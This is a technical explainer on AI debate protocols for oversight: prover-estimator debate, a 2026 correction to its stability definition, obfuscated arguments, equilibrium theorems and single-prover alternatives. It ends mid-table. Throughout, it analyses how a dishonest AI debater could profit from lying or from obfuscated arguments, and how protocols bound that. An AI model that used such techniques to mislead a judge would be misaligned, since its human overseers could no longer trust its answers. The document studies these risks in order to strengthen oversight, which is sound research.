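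The bound applies to Alice's average payoff over all questions. If Bob always gets one kind of question completely wrong, and that kind makes up 1 per cent of the total, a test that singles those questions out detects a gap of at most 0.02. If δ is larger than that, he has no reason to correct his estimates, and Alice could then gain by lying on every one of those questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that they do not prove the judge can always tell which debater is right.

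### Soundness without stability

The proof doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable. The number ρ affects only the stakes, which are at most 1. Alice gains nothing by using a splitting rule in which tiny errors about the subclaims change the answer to the parent claim, because the tests apply that same rule to Bob's draws. Bob has to be about right on average both about each subclaim Alice might pick and about what the subclaims imply together. The bound on Alice's payoff also holds when no model can answer the subclaims, for example if she splits an easy question into six intractable ones.

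Elizabeth Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments in her own debates, praised the technical work in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. But she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty she and Christiano described in 2020 was telling obfuscated arguments from long honest ones.

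Bob's strategy in the example with six modules raises the same difficulty. He could give the same estimates for a program whose six modules are all sound. An honest Alice would then lose the opening reward of 1/ρ² and win 1/6 when a person checked a module, so whether Bob gains from his false estimates depends on ρ.

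## The correction of July 2026: which true arguments an honest prover can win with

A limit on what a lying Alice can earn is useful only if an honest Alice can count on earning more. Bob's false estimates for a sound program show that she can't always do so. To deal with this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues required *stable* arguments in June 2025, in which small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun then found an error in the main theorem. The revision dated 23 July 2026 repairs it by changing the definition of stability and the estimates that Bob has to give.

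### Stability in the first version

In the 2025 version, Bob took the subclaims in order. He gave a probability for the first, the protocol used it to draw true or false, and he could take that draw into account when he estimated the second, which made his estimate a *conditional probability*. An argument was (ε, ρ)-stable if errors of less than ε in all the conditional probabilities changed the probability of the parent claim by less than ρε. ρ had to be below 1, so errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the parent claim. The blog post by Brown-Cohen and Irving uses the example of an argument in which someone who gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance should give the main claim about 95 per cent.

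Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 90 published papers support it, and 60 of them do. Bob gives each supporting paper a 90 per cent chance of being supportive, whatever the protocol has drawn so far. Draws from his probabilities will then give 45 or fewer supporting papers in fewer than one in 500 debates, so an error of 0.1 about each paper hardly affects the claim. But if a claim depends on a chain of ten steps that must all be right, and Bob gives each step a 95 per cent chance, the whole chain has only about a 60 per cent chance of being right.

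Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered stability a natural requirement for arguments that rest on fuzzy judgements. Scientists who combine the results of many studies already run a similar test, leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

### How conditional estimates help a liar

The program with one hidden fault shows what can go wrong when Bob's estimates depend on earlier draws. As before, he gives each of the six single-fault combinations a probability of 1/6, and Alice knows nothing about where the fault is. But under the 2025 rules, his probability for the module she picked was conditional on what the protocol had drawn for the modules before it.

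One time in six, the protocol draws "sound" for the first five modules. Bob's estimates allow for exactly one fault, so he must now give the sixth module zero probability of being sound. Alice picks the sixth and bets "too low". That module is sound five times in six, so she wins 5/6 of the stake on average. The other five times in six, the draw places the fault in one of the first five modules, and Bob must then say that every later module is certainly sound. Alice picks one of those, bets "too high" and wins 1/6 of the stake on average. Overall, she earns 5/18 of the final stake, about 0.28, by lying. The first version guaranteed an honest Alice less than 1/64 in a debate of this length, whatever the values of ε and ρ.

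Bob could avoid this by treating the modules as independent, but his estimates would then be inconsistent with his certainty that the program is faulty, and Alice could exploit that instead.

The argument for an honest Alice also had a gap. It applied stability to Bob's estimates, which requires his conditional probabilities to be close to the truth for every possible sequence of earlier draws, but Alice could compare them with the truth only along the one sequence the protocol had drawn.

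### What the revision changed

In the corrected protocol, Bob gives a joint distribution. In the next round, he has to defend the *marginal probability* of the subclaim Alice picks, which is its overall chance of being true, regardless of what the protocol drew for the others. In the example, this is 5/6 for every module, whatever the draw, so Alice can no longer gain from seeing the draw.

The new definition of stability uses marginal probabilities too. Compare the answers drawn from Bob's distribution with the true answers. An argument is *ρ-stable* at a given claim if, for every joint distribution Bob could give,

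P(the draw implies the wrong answer to the claim) ≤ ρ × (the largest chance that the draw is wrong about any one subclaim).

Errors may now grow from one level to the next by a factor of up to ρ, which is at least 1. If ρ is 4 and Bob has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about each subclaim, he has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about the parent claim.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
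|---|---|---|
| Bob's estimates | One subclaim at a time, given earlier draws | A joint distribution for all the subclaims |
| Probability he defends in the next round | Conditional on the draws | Marginal |
| Size of ρ | Below 1 | At least 1 |
| Growth of the stakes per round | 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) | ρ |
| Honest Alice's average payoff, at least | (1 − ε) × the opening stake | The opening stake, 1/ρ^(d+1) |
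| Bob's circuit grows with q like | q × 2^(2q) | q × 2^(3q) |

With ε at 0.1 and the old ρ at one half, the stakes grew by a factor of 80 per round. The factors in the corrected version are much smaller, so an honest Alice competes for a larger opening reward. The drawback is that the bound on the size of Bob's circuit is also larger, by a factor of 64 when there are six subclaims.

### Two-thirds majorities and step-by-step proofs

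The smallest ρ that works for an argument equals the *fractional block sensitivity*, a number complexity theorists already used. Li and colleagues built their own protocol on this equivalence.

A block is a set of subclaims whose true answers, if all reversed, would change the answer to the parent claim. Each block gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights of the blocks containing any given subclaim must add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight of all blocks that these constraints allow.

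Each draw from Bob's distribution is wrong about some set of subclaims, and the parent answer is wrong exactly when that set is a block. Dividing the probability of each block by Bob's largest error about any single subclaim gives numbers that satisfy the rule for weights. Their total is the ratio of the parent's error to that largest subclaim error, so the worst ratio Bob can produce is the fractional block sensitivity.

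For the claim supported by 60 papers out of 90, Bob has to call at least 15 supporting papers unsupportive to overturn the majority. His best strategy is to pick 15 of the 60 at random. He is then always wrong about the claim and wrong about each supporting paper a quarter of the time, so ρ is 4. If all 90 papers supported the claim, he would have to call 45 of them unsupportive, and ρ would be 2.

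A narrow majority is far less stable. If 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, reversing one is enough to overturn the majority. Bob can spread that reversal over 50 papers, so his error about each is only 2 per cent, and ρ is 50. Li and colleagues use the same case to show why such an argument is hard to check in their protocol, where Bob samples one of Alice's subclaims. With a two-thirds majority he has a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie, but with 50 out of 99 he may have to check every supporting paper.

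A proof whose q steps must all be right is a conjunction, which is as unstable as an argument with q parts can be. One wrong step reverses the verdict, so Bob can be completely wrong about the proof while being wrong about each step only 1 time in q, which makes ρ equal to q. An honest Alice who defends a proof with six steps at each of three levels can count on 1/6⁴, or 1/1,296. In ordinary recursive debate, a Bob who picks subclaims at random already finds a single flaw 1 time in 216, so the new protocol doesn't help her here. With two-thirds majorities at each level, she can count on 1/256, even if each claim has 90 subclaims.

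ρ depends on the answer as well as on the rule for combining subclaims. When a proof contains a wrong step and Alice correctly says so, ρ is 1, because Bob must be at least as wrong about that step as he is about the whole proof. So if Alice knows where a bug is, pointing it out is stable in a way that certifying a program is not.

### Why an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1)

In the honest strategy, Alice gives the right answer and splits each claim in a ρ-stable way. She always bets in the direction of the truth, then picks the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from its true answer.

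The rounds count down from d to 1, and round 0 is the person's judgement. With r = 1/ρ, the stake in round k is r^k, and the opening stake is r^(d+1). The error e_k is the distance of Bob's probability for the claim debated in round k from 0 if the claim is false, or from 1 if it is true.

At the opening, the protocol's draw matches Alice's answer with probability 1 − e_d, so she earns r^(d+1)(1 − e_d) on average.

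In round k, Bob's estimates for the subclaims imply a new probability for the current claim, with its own error u. Alice earns r^k(e_k − u) on average. She gains if his new estimates are closer to the truth than the old one, and loses if they are further away. Stability prevents u from exceeding ρ times his largest error about a subclaim, which is e_(k−1), because she picks that subclaim for the next round. Since r^k × ρ is r^(k−1), her average payoff in round k is at least

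r^k e_k − r^(k−1) e_(k−1).

(If Bob's probability is exactly right, she says so and earns zero, which also satisfies this bound.)

In the last round a person supplies the true answer, so Alice earns the whole remaining error, e_0. When we add up the rounds, every subtracted term cancels against the first term of the next round, and all that remains is r^d e_d. Together with the opening reward, her total is at least

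r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) e_d.

Since r is at most 1, the second term is never negative, and she earns at least r^(d+1), or 1/ρ^(d+1). (The sum in the revision appears to contain an index and sign slip. With the corrected terms, Alice's shortfall from 1/ρ^(d+1) is at most (r^(d+1) − r^d) times the initial error, which is zero or negative.)

In an example debate with ρ = 4 and two levels of splitting, Bob gives a true claim a 20 per cent chance. His largest error about a subclaim is 0.1 at the first split and 0.05 at the second, and he sets his estimates to do as much damage as stability allows.

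| Stage | Stake | Error in his current estimate | Error implied by his new estimates | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/64 | 0.8 | – | 0.003 |
| First round | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Second round | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.025 |
| Last round | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 |

Bob wins the second round, but he can do so only by leaving an error for the person to find. Alice's total is about 0.053. If Bob had told the truth throughout, she would have earned only 1/64, or about 0.016, so lying left him worse off.

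The 2025 proof focused on the last round in which Bob's error was above ε, and required the stakes to grow fast enough for Alice's gain in that round to outweigh everything she might have lost before. In the corrected proof, her gains and losses cancel round by round, so the stakes only have to grow by ρ.

The guarantee holds however much computing power Bob has, and it averages only over the protocol's own random draws. An honest Alice therefore has one strategy that earns at least this much against every Bob, on each question where her argument meets the conditions. If 1 per cent of questions have no stable argument and she lacks answers to the subclaims on another 1 per cent, the guarantee still covers at least 98 per cent of questions.

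The proof needs provability, the condition that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, because without those answers she would not know which way to bet or which subclaim to pick. Provability also rules out an easy way of getting stability. In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving pointed out that one can rewrite a problem using polynomials over a finite field, which provides plenty of independent evidence for any claim. But Alice could not use that evidence unless she could work out the values of the polynomials.

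### When the stakes grow too slowly

When all six modules are sound and Bob spreads an imaginary fault evenly over them, an honest Alice wins only the 1/6 from the person's check. If the protocol uses the correct ρ of 6, Bob does worse by lying, since he would have lost only 1/36 with an honest estimate. If the developer has set ρ to 2, he would have lost 1/4 with an honest estimate, so he does better by lying about a sound program. With one level of splitting, Bob gains from this lie whenever ρ is below the square root of 6, or about 2.4. With four levels the threshold is about 4.2, and it approaches 6 as more levels are added.

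A developer can't avoid the problem by always choosing a large ρ. A larger ρ lets an honest Alice win with more arguments, but it also makes her guaranteed payoff shrink faster as the number of levels grows. With four levels, the payoff falls from 1/32 at ρ = 2 to 1/7,776 at ρ = 6.

### Independent evidence

The first version had a general method for making arguments stable. If many independent pieces of evidence support every human judgement in an argument, Alice can replace each judgement with a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this from John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, and repeated the vote at every level of the argument. Each vote needs more than three copies of whatever lies below it, so an argument with ten levels needs more than 59,049 pieces of evidence for every judgement at the bottom.

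The method no longer works under the new definition. Suppose Alice supports each of the six modules with three separate checks and takes the majority. Under the old definition, two checks of the same module were unlikely to fail together, because each estimate had to be close to the truth regardless of what the protocol had drawn before. The new definition allows Bob any joint distribution, so he can pick a module at random and let two of its three checks fail together. He is then wrong about the program every time but wrong about each check 1 time in 9. The extra checks have raised ρ from 6 to 9.

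Evidence for the conclusion itself still helps. If nine separate arguments support a claim and a majority is enough, Bob has to overturn five of them, and ρ is 1.8. But Alice then has to defend whichever argument she picks, and if it is a six-step proof, ρ is 6 at the next level.

Another problem with votes, which neither definition addresses, is that a majority of the evidence may not establish the claim. Nine studies that copied the same faulty data set would give a stable argument for a false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody can check whether evidence is independent just by asking people about each piece. The judge has to know something about where the evidence came from, or the debaters have to argue about that too.

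### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Barnes argued that it does not, because an honest debater may often have no stable argument. When another commenter asked for an example of a claim without one, she replied that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition admits such proofs, but only with a ρ so large that they gain nothing. Her objection therefore applies to both versions. She also wrote that the protocol did not solve the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano, and called the paper's title "a bit misleading". She expected a new title in the next version, but the revision kept the old one.

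In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving had already given the defence that instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The 2025 paper adds that a developer could notice a lack of stable arguments from Alice's average payoff, which would fall below a known threshold. (That works only if Bob is playing well, since a careless Bob might pay out just as much to a liar.)

This reply is correct about the theorem, and Barnes did not dispute it. The disagreement is about how much the theorem matters. If the only arguments for most true answers to difficult questions were unstable, a developer who wanted those answers would have to get them another way, probably one with no guarantee.

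Nobody has measured how often stable arguments exist. Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims might be difficult to build in practice, or that debaters might usually be able to find a short, stable argument for anything they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments with people might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples to the second hope were easy to find, such as a model that learns to translate without supervision. It could learn what a sentence means without having an argument that a person could follow.

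She also suggested looking for a protocol that could detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where any flaw would be. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma about prime numbers is plausible, but has no similar intuition about which of ten intervals contains a factor of a given number. A protocol that could distinguish these cases might accept some long and unstable arguments without accepting obfuscated ones.

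Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, proposed collecting evidence from debates about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, in which the debaters can see the textbook but the judge can't. The dishonest debater can offer a different, correct proof, so checking the steps doesn't settle the question, and the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau noted that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like here. Irving also wanted new datasets, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too small or too weak in design to detect obfuscated arguments.

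A better protocol may not enable an honest prover to win with unstable arguments. Li and colleagues proved that if the best way of splitting a claim has a fractional block sensitivity of ρ at every step, then any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries to have a reasonable chance of finding a flawed subclaim, where d is the number of levels in the argument. For a proof with six steps at each of ten levels, that is about 60 million queries. They conclude that going further will require an assumption about how human judgements relate to one another.

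## Why the estimator's guarantee is a statement about best responses

Theorem 6.1 in the corrected paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues promises more to an honest Alice than it does to Bob. With V for Alice's payoff, its two claims are:

- Prover (completeness): there is a strategy A such that, for every B of any size, E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions.
- Estimator (soundness): for every strategy A there is a B of limited size such that, on average over the questions, E[V] ≤ P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

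Provability and stability may each fail on a fraction γ of the questions. The prover's claim is that Alice has a single strategy that works against every strategy of Bob's. The estimator's claim is that for each strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that works against it, so his strategy may depend on hers. In doubly-efficient debate, the claim for each side is that a single honest strategy works against every opponent.

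### What happens when Alice changes

In the program with one faulty module out of six, a Bob who gives each module a 1/6 chance of being the faulty one loses nothing on average to an Alice who can only guess.

Bob can fit his estimates to the new Alice, but he has to refit them each time she improves, whereas an honest Bob in doubly-efficient debate can keep the same strategy.

### The prover leads and the estimator follows

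A *Stackelberg equilibrium* describes a game in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees it before choosing a reply. In an approximate one:

1. For every strategy the leader might choose, the follower's reply is within alpha of the best response.
2. Given those replies, the leader's strategy earns within alpha of the most that any of its strategies would earn.

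A leader has to judge a new strategy by how it would do after the follower adapts to it, whereas a player in an ordinary equilibrium judges a new strategy against the opponent's current one.

Who moves first can decide the game. Suppose a coder hides a bug in one of ten files, a reviewer opens one file to look for it, and neither may randomise. Whoever moves first loses, because the other player can respond to that choice. The game has no ordinary equilibrium, since one of the two always wants to switch files.

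In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues make Alice the leader. She can safely commit to the honest strategy because it works against any strategy Bob uses. Bob can't go first in the proof, because the proof constructs his probabilities by running tests that depend on the strategy Alice has already chosen.

Randomising might give Bob a single strategy for all provers. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* proves that each player in a large game has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from a list. The length of the list grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies the opponent has. If the opponent is a neural network, that logarithm is roughly its number of weights, so Bob might need a list of billions of estimators. Theorem 6.1 also doesn't show that the best such list would be good enough, because it doesn't cover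 an Alice who randomises between strategies without revealing which one she drew.

Which player should lead depends on the game. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a prover who always argues for yes and a verifier who learns how much to believe the prover. The verifier has to lead in that game, because a prover who leads does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, a failure the paper calls "flood-the-zone". The prover's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. With equal numbers of yes and no cases, useless messages leave the verifier at 50 per cent and give the prover an average loss of 0.69. That loss rises to 1.20 if the messages let the verifier say 90 per cent in the yes cases and 10 per cent in the no cases. Alice has no such reason to keep Bob ignorant, because her opening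 reward rises when his estimate agrees with her answer. If she is honest, her opening reward is higher when Bob is better informed.

Anil and colleagues also show why a theorem has to cover every equilibrium. If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. If the verifier chooses first and sees the question only afterwards, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. This result assumes that a verifier who never errs is available. Hammond and Adam-Day allow errors and found that the equilibria and the complete and sound protocols can then differ. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) contains a similar proof for a game in which a translator presents a solver's answers, which may be wrong, to the verifier.

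### From two guarantees to right answers

Theorem 6.2 combines the prover's guarantee with the estimator's. Choose a small number ε and set η, the error in the estimator's guarantee, to ε/ρ^(d+1). Suppose alpha is below ε/ρ^(d+1), and provability and stability each fail on at most that fraction of questions. Then in every alpha-approximate equilibrium with Alice as leader,

P(correct) > 1 − 5ε.

To derive this, let g be the fraction of questions that Alice answers wrongly in such an equilibrium.

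Bob has a reply that limits her payoff to (1 − g)/ρ^(d+1) + η. His actual reply is at most alpha worse for him, so

Alice's payoff ≤ (1 − g)/ρ^(d+1) + η + alpha.

Alice could instead have committed to the honest strategy. She would then have earned 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a fraction 2ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, however Bob adapted. The proof allows for a loss of one point on each of the remaining questions, which leaves her at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1). Her actual strategy earns at most alpha less than that, so

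Alice's payoff ≥ (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) − alpha.

Both can hold only if

g ≤ 2ε + (η + 2 alpha) × ρ^(d+1) < 2ε + ε + 2ε = 5ε.

(Under the rules, Alice can lose slightly more than one point on a question whose subclaims she has wrong, but much less on one where only stability fails. The total stays within the allowance if ρ is at least 3. At ρ = 2, the same count gives just under 6ε.)

The same argument limited lying in doubly-efficient debate, but here the gap is 1/ρ^(d+1) instead of c − s. Because this gap is smaller, alpha must be much smaller too. An alpha of 0.01 limited wrong answers to 2 per cent when the honest side always won, but it sets no limit when the gap is 1/256.

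The derivation also works for an ordinary equilibrium in which neither debater randomises, because the honest strategy also does well against Bob's current strategy. But such an equilibrium may not exist, as in the ten-files example. An equilibrium with a leader always exists when the strategy sets are finite, as they are in this model.

Giving Alice the lead does not by itself make her honest. In the small game where a challenged liar loses nothing, A can lead with a lie and score 0, the same as for the truth, so the honest equilibrium is not the only one. Theorem 6.2 rules out every equilibrium in which more than a fraction 5ε of answers are wrong, because an honest commitment would have given Alice a higher payoff.

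Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Theorem 6.2 weaker than Theorem 6.1 in one respect, because it assumes provability throughout, while in Theorem 6.1 only the prover's guarantee needs it. They attribute the difference to how they wrote the definitions.

### Right on average

Even with a limit of 5ε on wrong answers, the wrong answers could all be in one group of questions, such as the 1 per cent that concern a payment system. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.002 would prevent Alice from getting all of those wrong, but η would have to shrink by a factor of 25, and the bound on Bob's size would grow by a factor of 625. Training a separate pair of debaters on payment questions alone, so that the average covers only those questions, would take fewer resources.

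The prover's guarantee applies to each question separately, so an honest Alice keeps it even if the developer's next batch of questions is completely different from the last, as long as her arguments still meet the conditions. Bob's estimates may stop working when the distribution of questions changes, because the proof fits them to the claims that arise from one distribution and one Alice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe an average-case analysis is necessary, but they leave making that precise as an open question. It isn't necessary for every recursive debate, since the protocol Li and colleagues propose gives Bob a guarantee on each question.

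### A small estimator exists, but the proof can't find it

The proof builds Bob by gradient descent, using an algorithm that Brown-Cohen and colleagues write "cannot be run". Each correction depends on how a test scores on the true answers to Alice's subclaims, and computing those answers may take exponential time. For example, if 80 per cent of claims about library calls are true, someone has to know that before raising Bob's estimate from 50 per cent. Nobody has the answers for claims about which interval contains a factor of a 2,048-bit number.

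The proof does establish that a short list of corrections is enough. Bob's circuit contains that list, with a test and a plus or minus sign for each correction. Access to the truth is needed to write the list but not to run the circuit.

A simpler case shows that a small program can exist even when nobody knows how to find it. For any yes-or-no question that mathematicians haven't settled, either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, but nobody knows which.

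*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a more general theorem of this type, in which the limit on the simulator's size does not depend on the function it imitates (Bob is the simulator here). So if the tests are limited, an answer that takes centuries to compute can have an imitation as small as that of an easy answer. This is why Bob can handle subclaims that neither debater can solve. But it also means that we can't infer how hard Bob is to find from a bound on his size.

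Training a neural network also uses gradient descent, but on the network's weights, and with payoffs from debates as feedback instead of the true answers to every subclaim. The trained Bob doesn't have to resemble the circuit in the proof, as long as he does about as well against Alice, but Theorem 6.1 gives no reason to expect training to produce such a Bob. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau asked Elizabeth Barnes why the paper hadn't changed her mind, and raised the possibility that the mere existence of small circuits for Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice. Her reply was about the other half of the theorem, the true arguments that an honest Alice can't win with.

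### One case in numbers

Suppose each claim has six subclaims, there are three levels of splitting, and ρ is 4. (A claim has this ρ if it needs the support of at least four of its six subclaims and exactly four are true.) Let ε be 0.05. Then ρ^(d+1) is 256, and the requirements of Theorem 6.2 are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Right answers guaranteed | More than 75% |
| Honest Alice's payoff, where the conditions hold | At least 1/256, or 0.0039 |
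| Alpha | Below 0.0002 |
| Questions on which provability may fail | 1 in 5,120 |
| Questions on which stability may fail | 1 in 5,120 |
| Bound on Bob's size, before hidden constants | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ × n |

The guarantee is 75 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent Alice would get by tossing a coin. Raising it to 95 per cent requires lowering ε to 0.01. Alpha must then be below 0.00004, and the bound on Bob's size becomes 25 times larger.

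With an alpha of 0.0002 and a final stake of 1, the pair is not close enough to equilibrium for the theorem to apply if either debater could win one extra full stake in every 5,000 debates by switching strategies.

The limits on provability and stability are strict because an honest Alice can lose hundreds of times more on one bad question than she gains on a good one. The limits could be looser if she can recognise the bad questions, because she can then say "about right" in every round and lose at most the opening reward. In that case, the same derivation works if each condition fails on 5 per cent of questions.

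The last row comes from the formula q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η². With these numbers, q × 2^(3q) × d² is about 14 million, and η² is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸. For a question of 1,000 bits, Bob's circuit would have up to 3.7 × 10¹⁷ gates, each of which may run Alice. The true number also depends on a constant that the proof doesn't specify. This is an upper bound, so it does not predict the size of a trained estimator, and a much smaller circuit may be enough.

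### What "comparable computation" means

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computational effort as comparable to that of Alice, his dishonest opponent, and measure it by counting calls to her strategy. The number of calls does not depend on how hard her subclaims are. In the factoring debate under the older rules, every known way for Bob to find the false interval takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length. Here the bound on calls grows in proportion to n. In complexity theory that is a large improvement, even though the multiplier in the numerical case is about 10¹⁴.

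The bound is also large compared with the argument. With six subclaims and three levels, the complete argument has only 216 claims at the bottom, so checking all of them would take far less work than the bound allows Bob. The paper claims a saving over checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q. Each further level multiplies the size of the full argument by q and Bob's bound by slightly more than ρ². For q = 6 and ρ = 4, these factors are 6 and about 16, so the bound is larger at every depth. For ρ = 2, they are 6 and about 4, so the bound eventually becomes smaller, but for questions of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.05 this happens only at about 93 levels.

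Better proofs may lower it, as they did for a cryptography problem closely related to Bob's. In that problem, a simulator has to imitate a few hidden bits so well that no test in a given class can distinguish the imitation from the original. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) lists a bound from 2014 and improves on it for high precision. For six hidden bits and the numerical case's tolerance of about 0.000024, the older formula gives a simulator about 5 × 10²⁵ times as complex as a test, and the 2015 formula gives 2 × 10¹⁸. Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, reduced this to about 10¹¹, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that, under a mild further restriction, simulators that treat the tests as black boxes can't do much better.

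Bob's problem is harder in some ways, since he must give a probability for each of the 64 combinations and the tests have access to those probabilities. The complexity of an earlier method by Dwork and colleagues grows more slowly with the number of combinations, but it also grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies available to Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided that method because 64 is small compared with the number of weights in a neural network. They leave open how small Bob can be when ρ is held constant.

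Irving's condition that both debaters share heuristics concerns what they know. He adds that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or her context. Two copies of one model share heuristics, but Theorem 6.1 does not cover them if they also have equal computing budgets, because the theorem may require Bob to run Alice a great many times.

### The guarantees side by side

| Guarantee | Who has it | Against which opponents | Computation needed | On which questions |
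|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 theorem | Whichever debater is on the true side | One strategy beats all | Unlimited | Every question |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Whichever debater is on the true side | One strategy for all, even with unlimited computing power | Polynomial, given a witness where one is needed | Every question that the procedure M covers |
| Prover (2026) | An Alice who answers and argues honestly | One strategy for all estimators of any size | No more than the strategies available to Alice allow | Each question with a provable and stable argument |
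| Estimator (2026) | Bob, whether or not the argument is stable | A separate strategy for each available prover | Up to order q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² gates that can call Alice | The average over one distribution of questions |

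## 2026: proofs that need no second debater

In debate, the judge depends on Bob to expose a lie. If Bob misses the flaw in Alice's argument, or has not learned to look for it, a false answer can win. Debate needs two AI models with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic. Their protocols have a single prover, Alice, and a judge who checks her claims without an opponent's help.

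The objection is stronger against prover-estimator debate than against doubly-efficient debate. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Bob beats an Alice with unlimited computing power, so the two don't have to be equally able, although Bob must be able to run the whole procedure and predict human answers. In prover-estimator debate, Irving expects a much stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob can't handle. The equilibrium theorems don't assume a truthful debater, but training still has to get close to an equilibrium.

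### The obstacle to using one prover

Single-prover protocols face limits when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement. Cryptographers often get around limits on proofs by using *arguments*, which only have to withstand cheaters with limited computing power. But *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that if the black box gives random answers, no argument much shorter than the computation can work for all computations that query it, even if the prover and verifier exchange messages.

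Chen and colleagues explain the result with a computation that asks many questions and whose output depends on every answer being right, so the judge would have to check them all. But Barbara and colleagues also note that researchers have built short arguments for some other kinds of oracle. Chen and colleagues look for similar exceptions and find one in computations that tolerate a few wrong answers and another in oracles with a simple algebraic structure.

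### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

The judge wants to know the output of a fixed procedure, written as a circuit, that puts ℓ questions to the human-judgement oracle. The oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The procedure is *ε-robust* if changing at most a fraction ε of the answers never changes the output. (If a changed answer leads to different later questions, only the original change counts towards ε.)

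Suppose Alice claims that most of 10,000 customer reviews complain about delivery, when only 4,500 do. She needs 5,001 complaints, so she has to falsify 501 answers, just over 5 per cent. If she had to write down all her answers in advance, a person who checked 90 of them at random against the reviews would have a 99 per cent chance of finding a false one. Polling a random sample of reviews without Alice's answers would also settle this question, but it would take more than 500 reviews to reach the same confidence. If the question depended on a procedure more complicated than counting, a poll might not settle it.

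Besides spot checks, the judge needs to know that Alice's answers lead to the output she claims and that she isn't making up each answer when asked.

### The protocol, step by step

The simplest protocol, from Theorem 4.1, covers procedures whose questions don't depend on earlier answers. It uses an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record. The verifier will probably reject a record that is far from every acceptable record, but it may accept one that is nearly acceptable.

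1. Alice runs the procedure and records every question and answer. She then gives the judge an interactive proof of proximity that these answers make the procedure output yes. At the end, the judge has a list of entries to read and a test to run on them.
2. Alice sends those entries. The judge runs the test, puts each of the questions to a person and compares the answers.
3. Alice proves that the procedure really asks these questions at those places in the record. This step involves no human judgement, so the delegation protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum works here.
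4. The judge accepts only if every check succeeds.

If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice passes every check. If it is no, robustness guarantees that no record within a fraction ε of the true one leads to yes, so the true entries would fail the test in step 2 except with probability 2^−(σ+2), where the judge chooses σ. Alice therefore has to send something other than the true entries. The judge is certain to catch a false answer by asking a person, and step 3 catches a false question except with probability 2^−(σ+2). Her chance of success is at most 2^−(σ+1). The theorem's bound is rounded up to 2^−σ, which is below 1 per cent when σ = 7.

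This holds for every Alice, including one with unlimited computing power. The honest Alice needs only polynomial time, so the protocol is doubly efficient.

Step 3 fails if later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a procedure might first ask which studies are sound and then ask more about those. Chen and colleagues handle this by running one proximity proof for each level of dependence, starting from the last. Alice could still exploit the middle levels, because the part of the procedure that chooses later questions may not be robust, and slightly different false records could lead to different questions. So she must first send a checksum for the record at each level. Different records that are close to the same record have different checksums, so she has at most one false version to defend.

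A more efficient protocol uses cryptography. Alice sends a short code, called a hash, that commits her to the entire record, and the judge opens 2/ε entries at random. With ε at 5 per cent, the judge opens 40 entries, and a record with more than 5 per cent false answers passes with probability at most 1/e², or about 14 per cent. The theorem's error bound is one half per run, so seven runs in a row bring it below 1 per cent. This version protects the judge only from cheaters who run in polynomial time, because an Alice who could find two records with the same hash could switch between them.

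The table leaves out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the length of a question or the strength of the cryptography. D is the depth of the circuit, d is the number of levels of dependent questions, and n is the length of the input.

| Setting | Which cheaters it covers | Oracle questions | Judge's own time |
|---|---|---|---|
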